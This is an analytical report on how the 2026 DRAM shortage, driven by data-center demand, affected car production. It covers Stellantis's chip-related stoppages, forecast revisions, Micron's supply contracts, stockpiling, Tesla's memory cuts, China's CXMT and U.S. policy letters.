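Fiat's production slowdown is the case most easily mistaken for a memory stoppage. On November 2 Stellantis, which owns Fiat, said that a shortage of a component for the control unit of its N3 GSE engine had significantly slowed production of some models. Sky TG24's *Stellantis, possibili stop a Mirafiori e Pomigliano per mancanza di componenti* (2026) quotes Stellantis as saying the effects could continue through November and December. The shortage had already reduced Fiat's sales volume and market share in October.

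Stellantis builds the three-cylinder N3 GSE engine in Termoli. It powers the Pandina, a small car made at Pomigliano d'Arco, and the 500 Hybrid, made at Mirafiori in Turin. Calvarano (2026), in *Fiat Pandina e 500 Hybrid, produzione a rischio fino a dicembre*, describes the missing component as a chip. Italian news reports name the parts maker Marelli as the supplier, but Calvarano notes no official confirmation.

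None of these reports identifies the chip as DRAM, which engine controllers don't normally need. AI could still be partly responsible if the chip is one of the basic types that Nexperia says other makers are neglecting in favor of data center products. But that shortage would be separate from the DRAM shortage, and more memory factories wouldn't end it.

Mirafiori also closed for other reasons during the same months.

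| Dates in 2026 | What happened at Mirafiori | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| August and September | Production stoppages | Missing engine components, according to Stellantis; unions also cited weak demand for the Fiat 500 |
| Two weeks in October | Production suspended | Weak orders |
| November 2–6 | Furloughs in the body shop | The chip shortage |
| November 2–8 | Furloughs for over 400 workers who make gearboxes for the Pandina and 500 Hybrid | Lower production of both cars |

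Evertiq doesn't name the engine components that were missing in August and September, so they may or may not have included the same chip.

Not all of Mirafiori's idle days count as production lost to the chip shortage, because the plant would have closed on some of them anyway for lack of orders. The Pandina is a clearer case of lost production, because it was Italy's best-selling car in the first nine months of the year and Stellantis could presumably have sold more. Some of those sales may only be delayed, if buyers are willing to wait.

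Even a serious loss of production at Fiat would be too small to notice in world totals. If Stellantis built 50,000 fewer cars, the loss would be about 0.05% of the roughly 92 million vehicles the industry builds in a year.

### Production in 2026 against earlier forecasts

Full-year production figures for 2026 aren't available yet, so the comparison uses recent forecasts. The data firm GlobalData updates its forecast every quarter, and the industry information service MarkLines publishes summaries. The earliest forecast used here, from before the memory shortage, comes from MarkLines' *Global Top 10 OEMs Production Forecast (Q2 2025)* (2025). The later figures come from MarkLines' editions for Q3 2025, Q1 2026 and Q2 2026.

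| Date of GlobalData's forecast | Light vehicles expected in 2026 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 91.4 million | – |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 93.77 million | Better trade conditions, continued Chinese subsidies |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About 95.0 million (calculated from the next revision) | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | 93.69 million | Conflict in the Middle East |
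| Second quarter of 2026 | 91.97 million | Weak Chinese market |

The 2026 total is therefore about 0.6 million higher, 1.8 million lower or 3 million lower than expected, depending on which earlier forecast is used. The forecast from the third quarter of 2025 is probably the fairest comparison, because it was the last one before memory prices jumped. Against that forecast, the shortfall is about 2%, compared with 11–12% in 2021.

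GlobalData's forecast of world production also rose by more than 2 million cars in one quarter of 2025, before memory chips were a problem. Such forecasts change too much to show a loss of one or two hundred thousand cars.

The timing of the cuts can also mislead. GlobalData attributed most of its largest forecast cut to China, even though the cut came in the second quarter of 2026, exactly when UBS had said disruptions could begin. It named the Middle East conflict as the principal reason for the previous cut. Both explanations leave some room for other causes. If China and the conflict explain 90% of the 3 million vehicles that GlobalData removed from its forecast between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, about 300,000 remain for everything else, including memory. The 90% is only an assumption, but it shows roughly how large a loss the total could hide.

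S&P Global's monthly revisions are more informative because they cover each region separately. In May, S&P cut its 2026 forecast for every region, by 500,000 vehicles in total, citing the Iran war, oil prices and weak demand in China. In June it raised its forecast for North America by 49,000, according to AutoInformed (2026). In August the same forecasters, by then called Mobility Global, cut their forecast for Greater China by 193,000 but raised their forecasts for all other regions, AutoInformed reported. Together, these changes raised the total forecast by about 194,000.

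The May and August updates don't mention memory. The forecasters probably wouldn't have raised their forecasts for Europe, Japan and North America in the same month if a lack of chips had been stopping assembly lines around the world. Toyota also seems confident, since it plans to build 10.5 million vehicles in 2027 (Vimal, 2026), although the target doesn't guarantee that it will get the parts.

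### What else reduced production

Several events unrelated to memory reduced production in 2026, and their effects could be wrongly attributed to the shortage. An earthquake in Kumamoto and a typhoon cost Japanese automakers about 65,000 vehicles. Mobility Global cut its North American forecast for Stellantis by 86,000 vehicles because of the timing of shutdowns, problems with inventory and new models, and tariffs on cars built in Mexico. Counterpoint Research says stressed household finances and fuel prices also affect automakers' production plans.

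In May, S&P Global saw early evidence that the war was also leading some automakers to bring production forward in case parts or raw materials ran short. This makes output look strong in the spring and weak in the autumn, even if the total for the year is the same.

China matters most because its market is so large and its automakers use so much memory. Retail sales of passenger cars there fell 27.1% in October from a year earlier, to 1.6 million, according to Yicai Global. In the first ten months they fell 22.3%, or about 4.3 million cars, to 14.9 million. In January S&P Global expected Chinese sales to fall by only 267,000 in the whole year, though it may define sales differently.

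Prices and unsold stocks help show whether a market is short of cars or buyers. When cars are scarce, as in 2021, dealers run out and prices rise. In China, prices fell in 2026 and unsold stocks were growing by May. This is consistent with people buying less and hard to explain by a lack of chips.

Exports made up for part of the fall. *Chinese vehicle sales across the world declined 9% in October* (Leggett, 2026) reports a much smaller decline for Chinese vehicles worldwide than Yicai Global does for the home market. In October, GlobalData lowered its forecast of world sales because of China but saw "a brighter picture" elsewhere (Leggett, 2026, *GlobalData revises world vehicle sales forecast down on weaker China*). A month later, GlobalData called 2026 a "somewhat disappointing year" after three years of growth (Partridge, 2026, *Global Light Vehicle sales remain steady in October 2026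 but lack growth*).

Weak demand may also have concealed a memory shortage. An automaker that receives 90% of the chips it planned for can still meet demand if its sales have fallen by 20%. The lack of stoppages in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that automakers in China have enough memory than it would be if sales were growing.

### How automakers could build fewer cars without stopping

Higher memory prices could reduce car production without a stoppage if they made cheap cars unprofitable. Suppose a basic car in China sells for CNY 60,000 and earns the automaker 1.5%, or CNY 900. Bosch's lowest estimate of the added cost in 2027, CNY 2,000 for memory, circuit boards and capacitors, would turn that profit into a loss of CNY 1,100. But if only DRAM prices rose, a 300% increase on $24 worth of DRAM would add about CNY 480, leaving a profit of about CNY 420. The case for dropping cheap models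 therefore depends heavily on whether Bosch's estimates are right.

Even a car that loses money is often worth building for a while. Suppose the original cost includes CNY 52,000 for parts and labor and CNY 7,100 for the car's share of fixed costs, such as the factory and past development. If parts then cost CNY 2,000 more, each car still contributes CNY 6,000 toward those fixed costs, which the automaker has to pay anyway, so the company would lose more by ending production. The calculation changes when the model is due for replacement, because the company can still avoid the cost of developing a new one. Cheap models might therefore disappear years after memory prices rose, and dropping them would look like an ordinary product decision.

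An automaker could instead raise the price of the basic car by CNY 2,000, or 3.3%. If sales fall by 2% for every 1% increase in price (an assumption, since this differs between markets), a model that sold 100,000 a year would sell about 93,300. The automaker would then build about 6,700 fewer cars a year, even though no factory had run out of parts.

There is little sign so far that the cheapest cars are disappearing in China. If they were, the average price should rise, but electric and plug-in hybrid cars were still cheaper on average in October 2026 than in 2023. However, Chinese automakers have been cutting prices across the board, which could hide a modest shift toward expensive models.

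### What data would show it

The best evidence would be production figures for each model, together with the type and amount of memory it contains. One could then compare models that depend on scarce memory with similar ones that don't:

effect of memory ≈ change in output of exposed models − change in output of similar, less exposed models

If production of small cars with LPDDR4 fell by 12% and production of similar cars with little or no DRAM fell by 9%, the memory shortage might explain about 3 percentage points of the larger drop. Weak demand, tariffs and fuel prices should affect both groups in roughly the same way, so comparing the groups largely removes their effects. The comparison would overstate the effect of the shortage if buyers who couldn't get a car with LPDDR4 bought one from the other group instead.

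Production figures for each trim level would also help. An automaker short of memory might build the same number of cars but fewer with large screens or better driver assistance, and total production figures would not show the change. S&P Global told dealers in February to expect features to vary by trim or even by the week a car was built.

Automakers rarely publish which memory is in which car, so outsiders will probably have to rely on indirect signs. Long waits and rising prices for models with a lot of memory, while other models are easy to get, would point to a chip shortage. So would unfinished cars parked outside a factory, as at Ford in 2021. Furlough notices can be even more useful, because a union may give the dates of a closure, the number of workers and the reason. The Italian notices made it possible to distinguish the effect of a missing chip at Mirafiori from that of a lack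 of orders.

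## What automakers, suppliers and governments are doing

Automakers kept their assembly lines running in 2026 mainly by paying more for memory. They can also sign long-term contracts or stockpile, but these measures only change which buyers get the existing chips. Adding supply, or designing cars that need less of the scarce memory, usually takes more than a year.

### Long-term contracts

In July 2026 Micron announced "strategic customer agreements" with nine companies in the car industry.

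| Announced | Companies | What Micron disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | General Motors | "Committed supply", covering low-power DRAM and two types of flash |
| July 6 | Ford | Long-term supply of memory and storage |
| July 16 | Astemo, Denso, Harman, Hyundai Mobis, Joynext, Qualcomm and Visteon | "Greater certainty around supply and pricing" |

Such an agreement can help as soon as it takes effect because it puts the customer ahead of buyers without one. Micron (2026) also said in its July 16 announcement that the agreements support investment in manufacturing capacity, but any extra chips from that investment will come later.

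Micron disclosed no volumes, prices or end dates when it announced its deals with GM (Micron, 2026) and Ford (Micron, 2026), or in its later announcement about suppliers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GM has secured memory for all of its cars or only some. "Low-power DRAM" could mean either LPDDR4 or LPDDR5. Micron stressed GM's next-generation vehicles, so the contract may do less for the models GM builds today.

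The agreements probably don't fix prices either, as Denso's lower profits suggest. Counterpoint Research says they give customers "contracted volumes and pricing visibility", but a customer can know how Micron will set prices without getting low ones.

A contract also doesn't necessarily give an automaker priority over data centers. Micron had signed 16 agreements by June, including the nine car industry agreements. The 16 also cover cloud and AI infrastructure companies (Han, 2026, *Micron SCA covers 7 auto customers, boosts supply chain*).

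The customer also takes on a risk. If an automaker agrees to buy memory for 1 million cars at $100 per car, on take-or-pay terms, and then builds only 850,000, it will have paid $15 million for chips it doesn't need. It might be able to resell them while memory is scarce, but in a glut it would lose most of the money.

### Stockpiling

According to S&P Global's *AI-driven DRAM shortages strain automakers* (2026), some customers are ordering more DRAM than they need as a precaution. This is sensible for a single company, but S&P Global describes it as "artificially amplifying short-term DRAM demand".

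For an automaker that builds 500,000 cars a year with $100 of memory in each, an extra 24 weeks of stock would cost about $23 million. Borrowing that money at 8% would cost about $1.8 million a year in interest, or less than $4 per car, which is little compared with the cost of a stopped assembly line. The larger risk is that memory prices fall. If they halved, the stock would lose about $11.5 million in value.

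If memory makers can't increase output, a supplier that stockpiles chips leaves fewer for the others. Suppose a memory maker ships 100 chips a week to ten suppliers that use ten each. To build up 20 weeks of stock, one supplier orders 20 chips a week for 20 weeks. If the memory maker fills that order, the other nine suppliers share 80 chips a week, and each gets about 11% less than it needs. If all ten suppliers try the same thing, they order 200 chips a week, but the memory maker still ships 100 and nobody builds up any stock. The extra orders push up the price without increasing the number of cars built.

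The car industry as a whole would find it very hard to rebuild its reserves. Returning DDR4 stocks to their earlier level of 31 weeks would take about 24 weeks' worth of chips on top of what factories need for current production.

### Moving to LPDDR5X

Several Chinese automakers have chosen LPDDR5X memory for their most powerful driving computers. Counterpoint cites XPeng's Turing chip, Li Auto's M100 and NIO's NX9031, which has a 512-bit memory interface.

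The width of the connection matters because

data per second = number of data wires × speed per wire

LPDDR4 can carry at most about 273 GB per second over 512 wires. LPDDR5 can carry about 410 GB, and LPDDR5X is faster still. A driving computer that runs large neural networks on images from many cameras needs that speed, so XPeng, NIO and Li Auto would probably have wanted the newer memory even without a shortage.

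For other automakers, the LPDDR4 shortage is one more reason to switch to newer memory. Switching helps only the models they redesign, and a redesign can take two years or more. It also makes them compete with data centers for chips. Counterpoint writes that AI and data center demand has "first claim on leading-edge output", meaning the output of the most advanced production lines.

LPDDR5 and LPDDR6 are still the better choice for a car that will be in production after 2028, because an automaker that stays with LPDDR4 may eventually have no supplier. S&P Global says the newer memory is "not immune" to competition from data centers, but the main risk from that competition is high prices.

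### Consumer-grade memory

A supplier that can't get automotive-grade chips could use memory made for phones or PCs in parts of the car that don't affect safety, such as a rear-seat screen. These chips work the same way, but the chipmaker hasn't put them through the AEC-Q100 tests, so the supplier has to run its own tests on the unit and decide whether the chips will last.

If one more of these units in every 100 fails and each repair costs $1,000, the average cost per car rises by $10. That is acceptable if the automaker would otherwise have to sell the car without the screen. But if a unit warns the driver or helps control the car, its failure could injure someone.

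Entertainment and safety functions are often hard to separate because many cockpit systems use the same processor and memory for music, the speedometer and the rearview camera. In 2021 Tesla recalled about 135,000 cars in the United States because flash memory in the touchscreen computer wore out, which could disable the rearview camera display. Although the memory was flash rather than DRAM, the recall shows how a fault in an entertainment computer can become a safety problem. As automakers move more functions to central computers, they have fewer places where they can safely use consumer-grade chips.

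It's also doubtful that consumer-grade memory would save money. By the end of 2026, an automaker with a contract was probably paying roughly $7 to $13 per gigabyte for memory, if the estimates of 2025 prices and later increases are right, while DDR5 for PCs cost about $30 on the spot market. Consumer-grade LPDDR4 isn't a lasting substitute, since Samsung is withdrawing its phone version too. Consumer-grade memory could cover a supplier's shortage for a few months, but probably not for the rest of a model's production.

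### Removing features or building different cars

S&P Global thinks removing features from cars, known as decontenting, is one of the hardest ways to use less memory, though it looks like the easiest. The cockpit features that use the most DRAM, such as large displays, advanced graphics and AI assistants, often attract buyers to a brand, especially in China. Regulations require many driver-assistance features, particularly in Europe, and others earn points in safety ratings. Automakers have a little more freedom to leave out automated driving, but they hope to sell upgrades and subscriptions for it later, which they can't do if the car lacks the hardware.

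A rough calculation supports S&P's view. If an automaker saves $80 per car by dropping an AI assistant that needs 8 GB of memory, it saves $8 million on 100,000 cars. If each lost sale costs the company $4,000, losing 2,000 buyers, or 2%, would wipe out that saving. On those terms, it may be worth dropping an assistant that few owners use, but probably not a large screen.

Automakers often install extra DRAM, and better software could free some of it, so they may be able to use less memory without removing features. The engineering takes time, and automakers have to be sure that future updates will still fit in the smaller memory.

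S&P expects that, if DRAM becomes scarcer, automakers will change which cars they build rather than what they put in them. They would shift production toward expensive models to protect their margins, and accept somewhat lower total sales. An automaker can do this much faster than it can redesign a computer, because the cars already exist. But it needs buyers for the expensive models. Automakers could reasonably count on finding them in 2021, when dealers could sell almost anything they received, but much less so in China in 2026, where both sales and prices were falling.

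### Tesla's chips and its planned factory

Tesla has gone further than most automakers in changing its plans for memory, though most of the changes concern robots.

| Chip | Memory first planned | Memory after the changes | First use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4.5 | 32 GB | 24 GB | Cars | Tesla reportedly cancelled it in December 2026 |
| AI5 | 144 GB | 96 GB | Optimus robots | Volume production planned for 2027 |
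| AI6 | 216 GB | 144 GB | Optimus robots | In development |

On October 1, Elon Musk said Tesla would halve the memory for its AI5 chip from 144 GB to 72 GB. The next day he raised the figure to 96 GB, making the final cut one third, according to cnBeta's Chinese-language article *Musk First Halves Memory of Tesla's AI5 Chip, Then Raises It to 96GB* (2026). Musk explained that at 72 GB Tesla would have been the only company using the lowest-density version of the memory. A memory maker has little reason to keep producing a version that only one customer buys.

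Musk attributed the original cut to the supply and cost of memory for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. The Korean-language article *Memory Too Expensive: Tesla Reportedly Cuts AI4.5 Capacity by 25%* (Park, 2026) reports that Tesla will use AI5 in the robots first and keep the AI4 family in its cars. The AI5 change is good evidence that memory is expensive and hard to get in large amounts, but it does not directly affect car production.

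Musk said in November that memory had become too expensive and that Tesla would cut the memory in AI4.5, a chip for its cars, to 24 GB and use LPDDR5X. He expected little loss of performance because memory speed limited the chip more than memory capacity did. About ten days later, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Tesla had canceled the chip.

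In *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites*, Faisal (2026) attributes the cancellation to the switch to LPDDR5X, which was supposed to save energy but left the chip unable to move data fast enough. Park describes LPDDR5X as faster than Tesla's previous memory, which is hard to reconcile with this. The likely explanation is that AI4 uses GDDR6, a graphics-card DRAM that carries more data per wire than LPDDR5X. If so, Faisal's headline overstates the role of the shortage. High prices led Tesla to use less memory, but the reported reason for cancelling the chip was technical.

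Tesla has reportedly cancelled its AI4.5 in-car chip over memory bandwidth, though it hasn't confirmed the decision. Musk had expected production of the chip to begin around mid-2027, so no cars were being held back for it. Tesla's cars will keep using AI4, which Musk says now costs twice as much because of memory and storage prices. According to ITHome's *Tesla Said to Cancel AI4.5 In-Car Chip Over Memory Bandwidth* (2026), the company is studying how to adapt AI5 and AI6 for cars, and the chips may need additional safety protections.

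Musk's January plan for a Tesla chip factory has since become Terafab, a joint venture with his rocket company, SpaceX. Mochizuki and colleagues had taken the plan to mean a memory factory. Terafab was due to reach volume production in the third quarter of 2028, but MyDrivers' Chinese-language report *Tesla's In-House Chips Run Into Trouble?* (2026) says it is behind schedule and that Musk has publicly acknowledged he may miss his target.

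Even on the original schedule, Terafab would have come too late for the shortage of 2026 and 2027. Tesla has never produced DRAM, and even Micron, which has done so for decades, needs two years or more to bring a new factory into operation. Few other automakers could consider such a project.

### Memory from China

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the most likely new source of automotive memory. It had no DRAM qualified to AEC-Q100 in February 2026, but by May S&P Global said it was beginning to increase production of automotive-grade DRAM. Counterpoint reported in August that CXMT was making progress toward certifying its automotive LPDDR5. It also reported that BYD had bought a stake in CXMT and that CXMT's memory was appearing in BYD cars.

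BYD's use of CXMT chips in its cars doesn't yet show that CXMT can supply the industry at scale. The first deliveries may be small, or BYD may use the chips in systems where it has chosen not to require full qualification. As a CXMT shareholder, BYD may also get chips that other automakers can't.

CXMT is expanding a factory in Shanghai that should have two to three times the capacity of its headquarters in Hefei. Equipment is due to arrive in late 2026, and mass production is due to start in 2027. The company filed in December 2025 to raise 29.5 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on the stock market for new technology and production lines. But the Shanghai factory will also make memory for servers, PCs and other electronics, and S&P expects most Chinese output to go to large buyers in those markets at first.

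Other automakers could still benefit indirectly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron will have wafers to spare if Chinese phone and computer makers buy more from CXMT. SK Hynix, for example, got about 30% of its 2024 revenue from China. S&P thinks the spare wafers could ease the shortage of automotive memory, but the three companies could just as well use them for data centers, as they have done with their other capacity.

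Politics makes CXMT a risky choice for cars sold in the United States. The Defense Department has put it on the Section 1260H list of companies it links to China's military. In February the department briefly published a version of the list without CXMT, then withdrew it. In July Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick not to authorize American purchases of Chinese memory (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick*, 2026).

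The two lawmakers wanted to prohibit Chinese memory in AI systems, data centers, federal computers and critical infrastructure, but they didn't specifically ask for a ban in cars. They also wanted CXMT added to the Entity List, which mainly restricts exports to listed companies. That could slow CXMT's expansion by making equipment harder to buy. The 1260H list mainly affects the Defense Department's purchases.

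An automaker may build a car for eight years after choosing its memory, and few would want to rely on the rules on Chinese memory staying the same for that long. S&P reports that automakers and suppliers are evaluating Chinese DRAM mainly for cars they won't sell in the United States. An automaker that used it only in those cars would need to test and approve two versions of the computers in any model it sells everywhere.

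### What the U.S. government was asked to do

On April 14 Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Lutnick asking him to work with Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix so that the American car industry would be "fully supplied". He wrote that automakers in Ohio were warning that assembly lines could stop as early as May. Moreno didn't name a company or plant, and no automaker has confirmed such a stoppage. His office's press release is headlined *Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad* (2026), but his letter asks the government to give priority to domestic demand and doesn't mention export restrictions.

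On June 3 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents automakers, and eight other trade groups wrote to Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The others represent retailers and makers of medical devices, as well as internet and telecommunications companies. The letter, NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026), asks the government to consider seven measures:

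- supporting faster expansion of memory factories in the United States and allied countries
- using trade and investment agreements to strengthen supply
- ensuring that memory capacity "adequately serves all segments of the market"
- checking whether the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, could help
- making it easier to redesign products or use other suppliers
- removing regulations that hold back memory production
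- monitoring supply and demand

Most of these measures would help only after new factories open. Faster approval of redesigned products might help sooner, but it would do more for medical devices than for cars. In the United States, automakers certify their own cars instead of waiting for regulators to approve each new model before it goes on sale, and most of the delay comes from tests that they and their suppliers choose to do.

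The third request is the only one that could quickly move chips from data centers to automakers, but the nine groups didn't explain how the government should carry it out. The government could press memory makers informally, attach conditions to subsidies, or order them to reserve a share of output. The groups compete with one another for memory, so they may not agree on which option they want.

The Commerce and Treasury departments didn't immediately respond to requests for comment on the trade groups' letter, according to Insurance Journal's *Automakers, Retailers Warn Memory-Chip Shortage Is Impacting Prices* (2026). On July 22 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to ask Commerce Secretary Lutnick how he planned to address the groups' concerns, and set a deadline of August 15 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His question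 suggests Commerce had given no public answer in the seven weeks since the groups wrote.

Khanna also blamed the administration for reported delays in CHIPS Act subsidies to Samsung and SK Hynix. The delays may matter for American chipmaking, but the projects he described would do little to ease the shortage for automakers, because SK Hynix planned to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Indiana and Samsung planned to make advanced logic chips in Texas.

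### The case for serving the highest bidder

Memory makers defend how they divide their output partly through SEMI, a trade association whose 3,000 members include chipmakers and their suppliers. On July 1 SEMI wrote to Lutnick, Bessent and two other cabinet members. SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026) warned against "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions" and argued that investment and long-term contracts were already addressing the shortage. SEMI expected spending on equipment for the main type of memory factory to rise 29% in 2026, to $52 billion, and another 11% in 2027. It also asked the government for help, including extending a tax credit for chip factories beyond 2026.

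The economic argument against price caps and quotas is that high prices fund new factories and direct scarce chips to the buyers who value them most. If governments hold prices down in a shortage but don't compensate memory makers for losses in a glut like the one in 2023, the makers will build less. A quota for automakers wouldn't produce any more chips, and it would weaken their incentive to move to newer memory.

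SEMI's members profit from high prices, and its evidence that supply is responding is mixed. It projects that memory makers' output will grow 19% a year, but DRAM shipments were only about 4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The 19% figure may include flash, which makers have been expanding faster than DRAM.

Automakers can also argue that their needs are small. If their roughly 3% share of the world's DRAM met only 80% of their needs, filling the gap would take about 0.75% of total output, which would barely affect data centers. But makers of medical devices and telecommunications equipment could make the same argument, and exceptions for all of them would take a larger share of output.

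An automaker with healthy profits shouldn't need an exception to market allocation. GM could pay about $480 for the memory in a typical car, at DDR5's November spot price, and still make money on a $50,000 pickup. The argument for leaving allocation to the market is weaker when a supplier needs LPDDR4 and can't redesign its product before production of the chip ends, or when big customers have already reserved the output for years ahead. A higher bid does little for a supplier in either position if no memory maker has chips left to sell.
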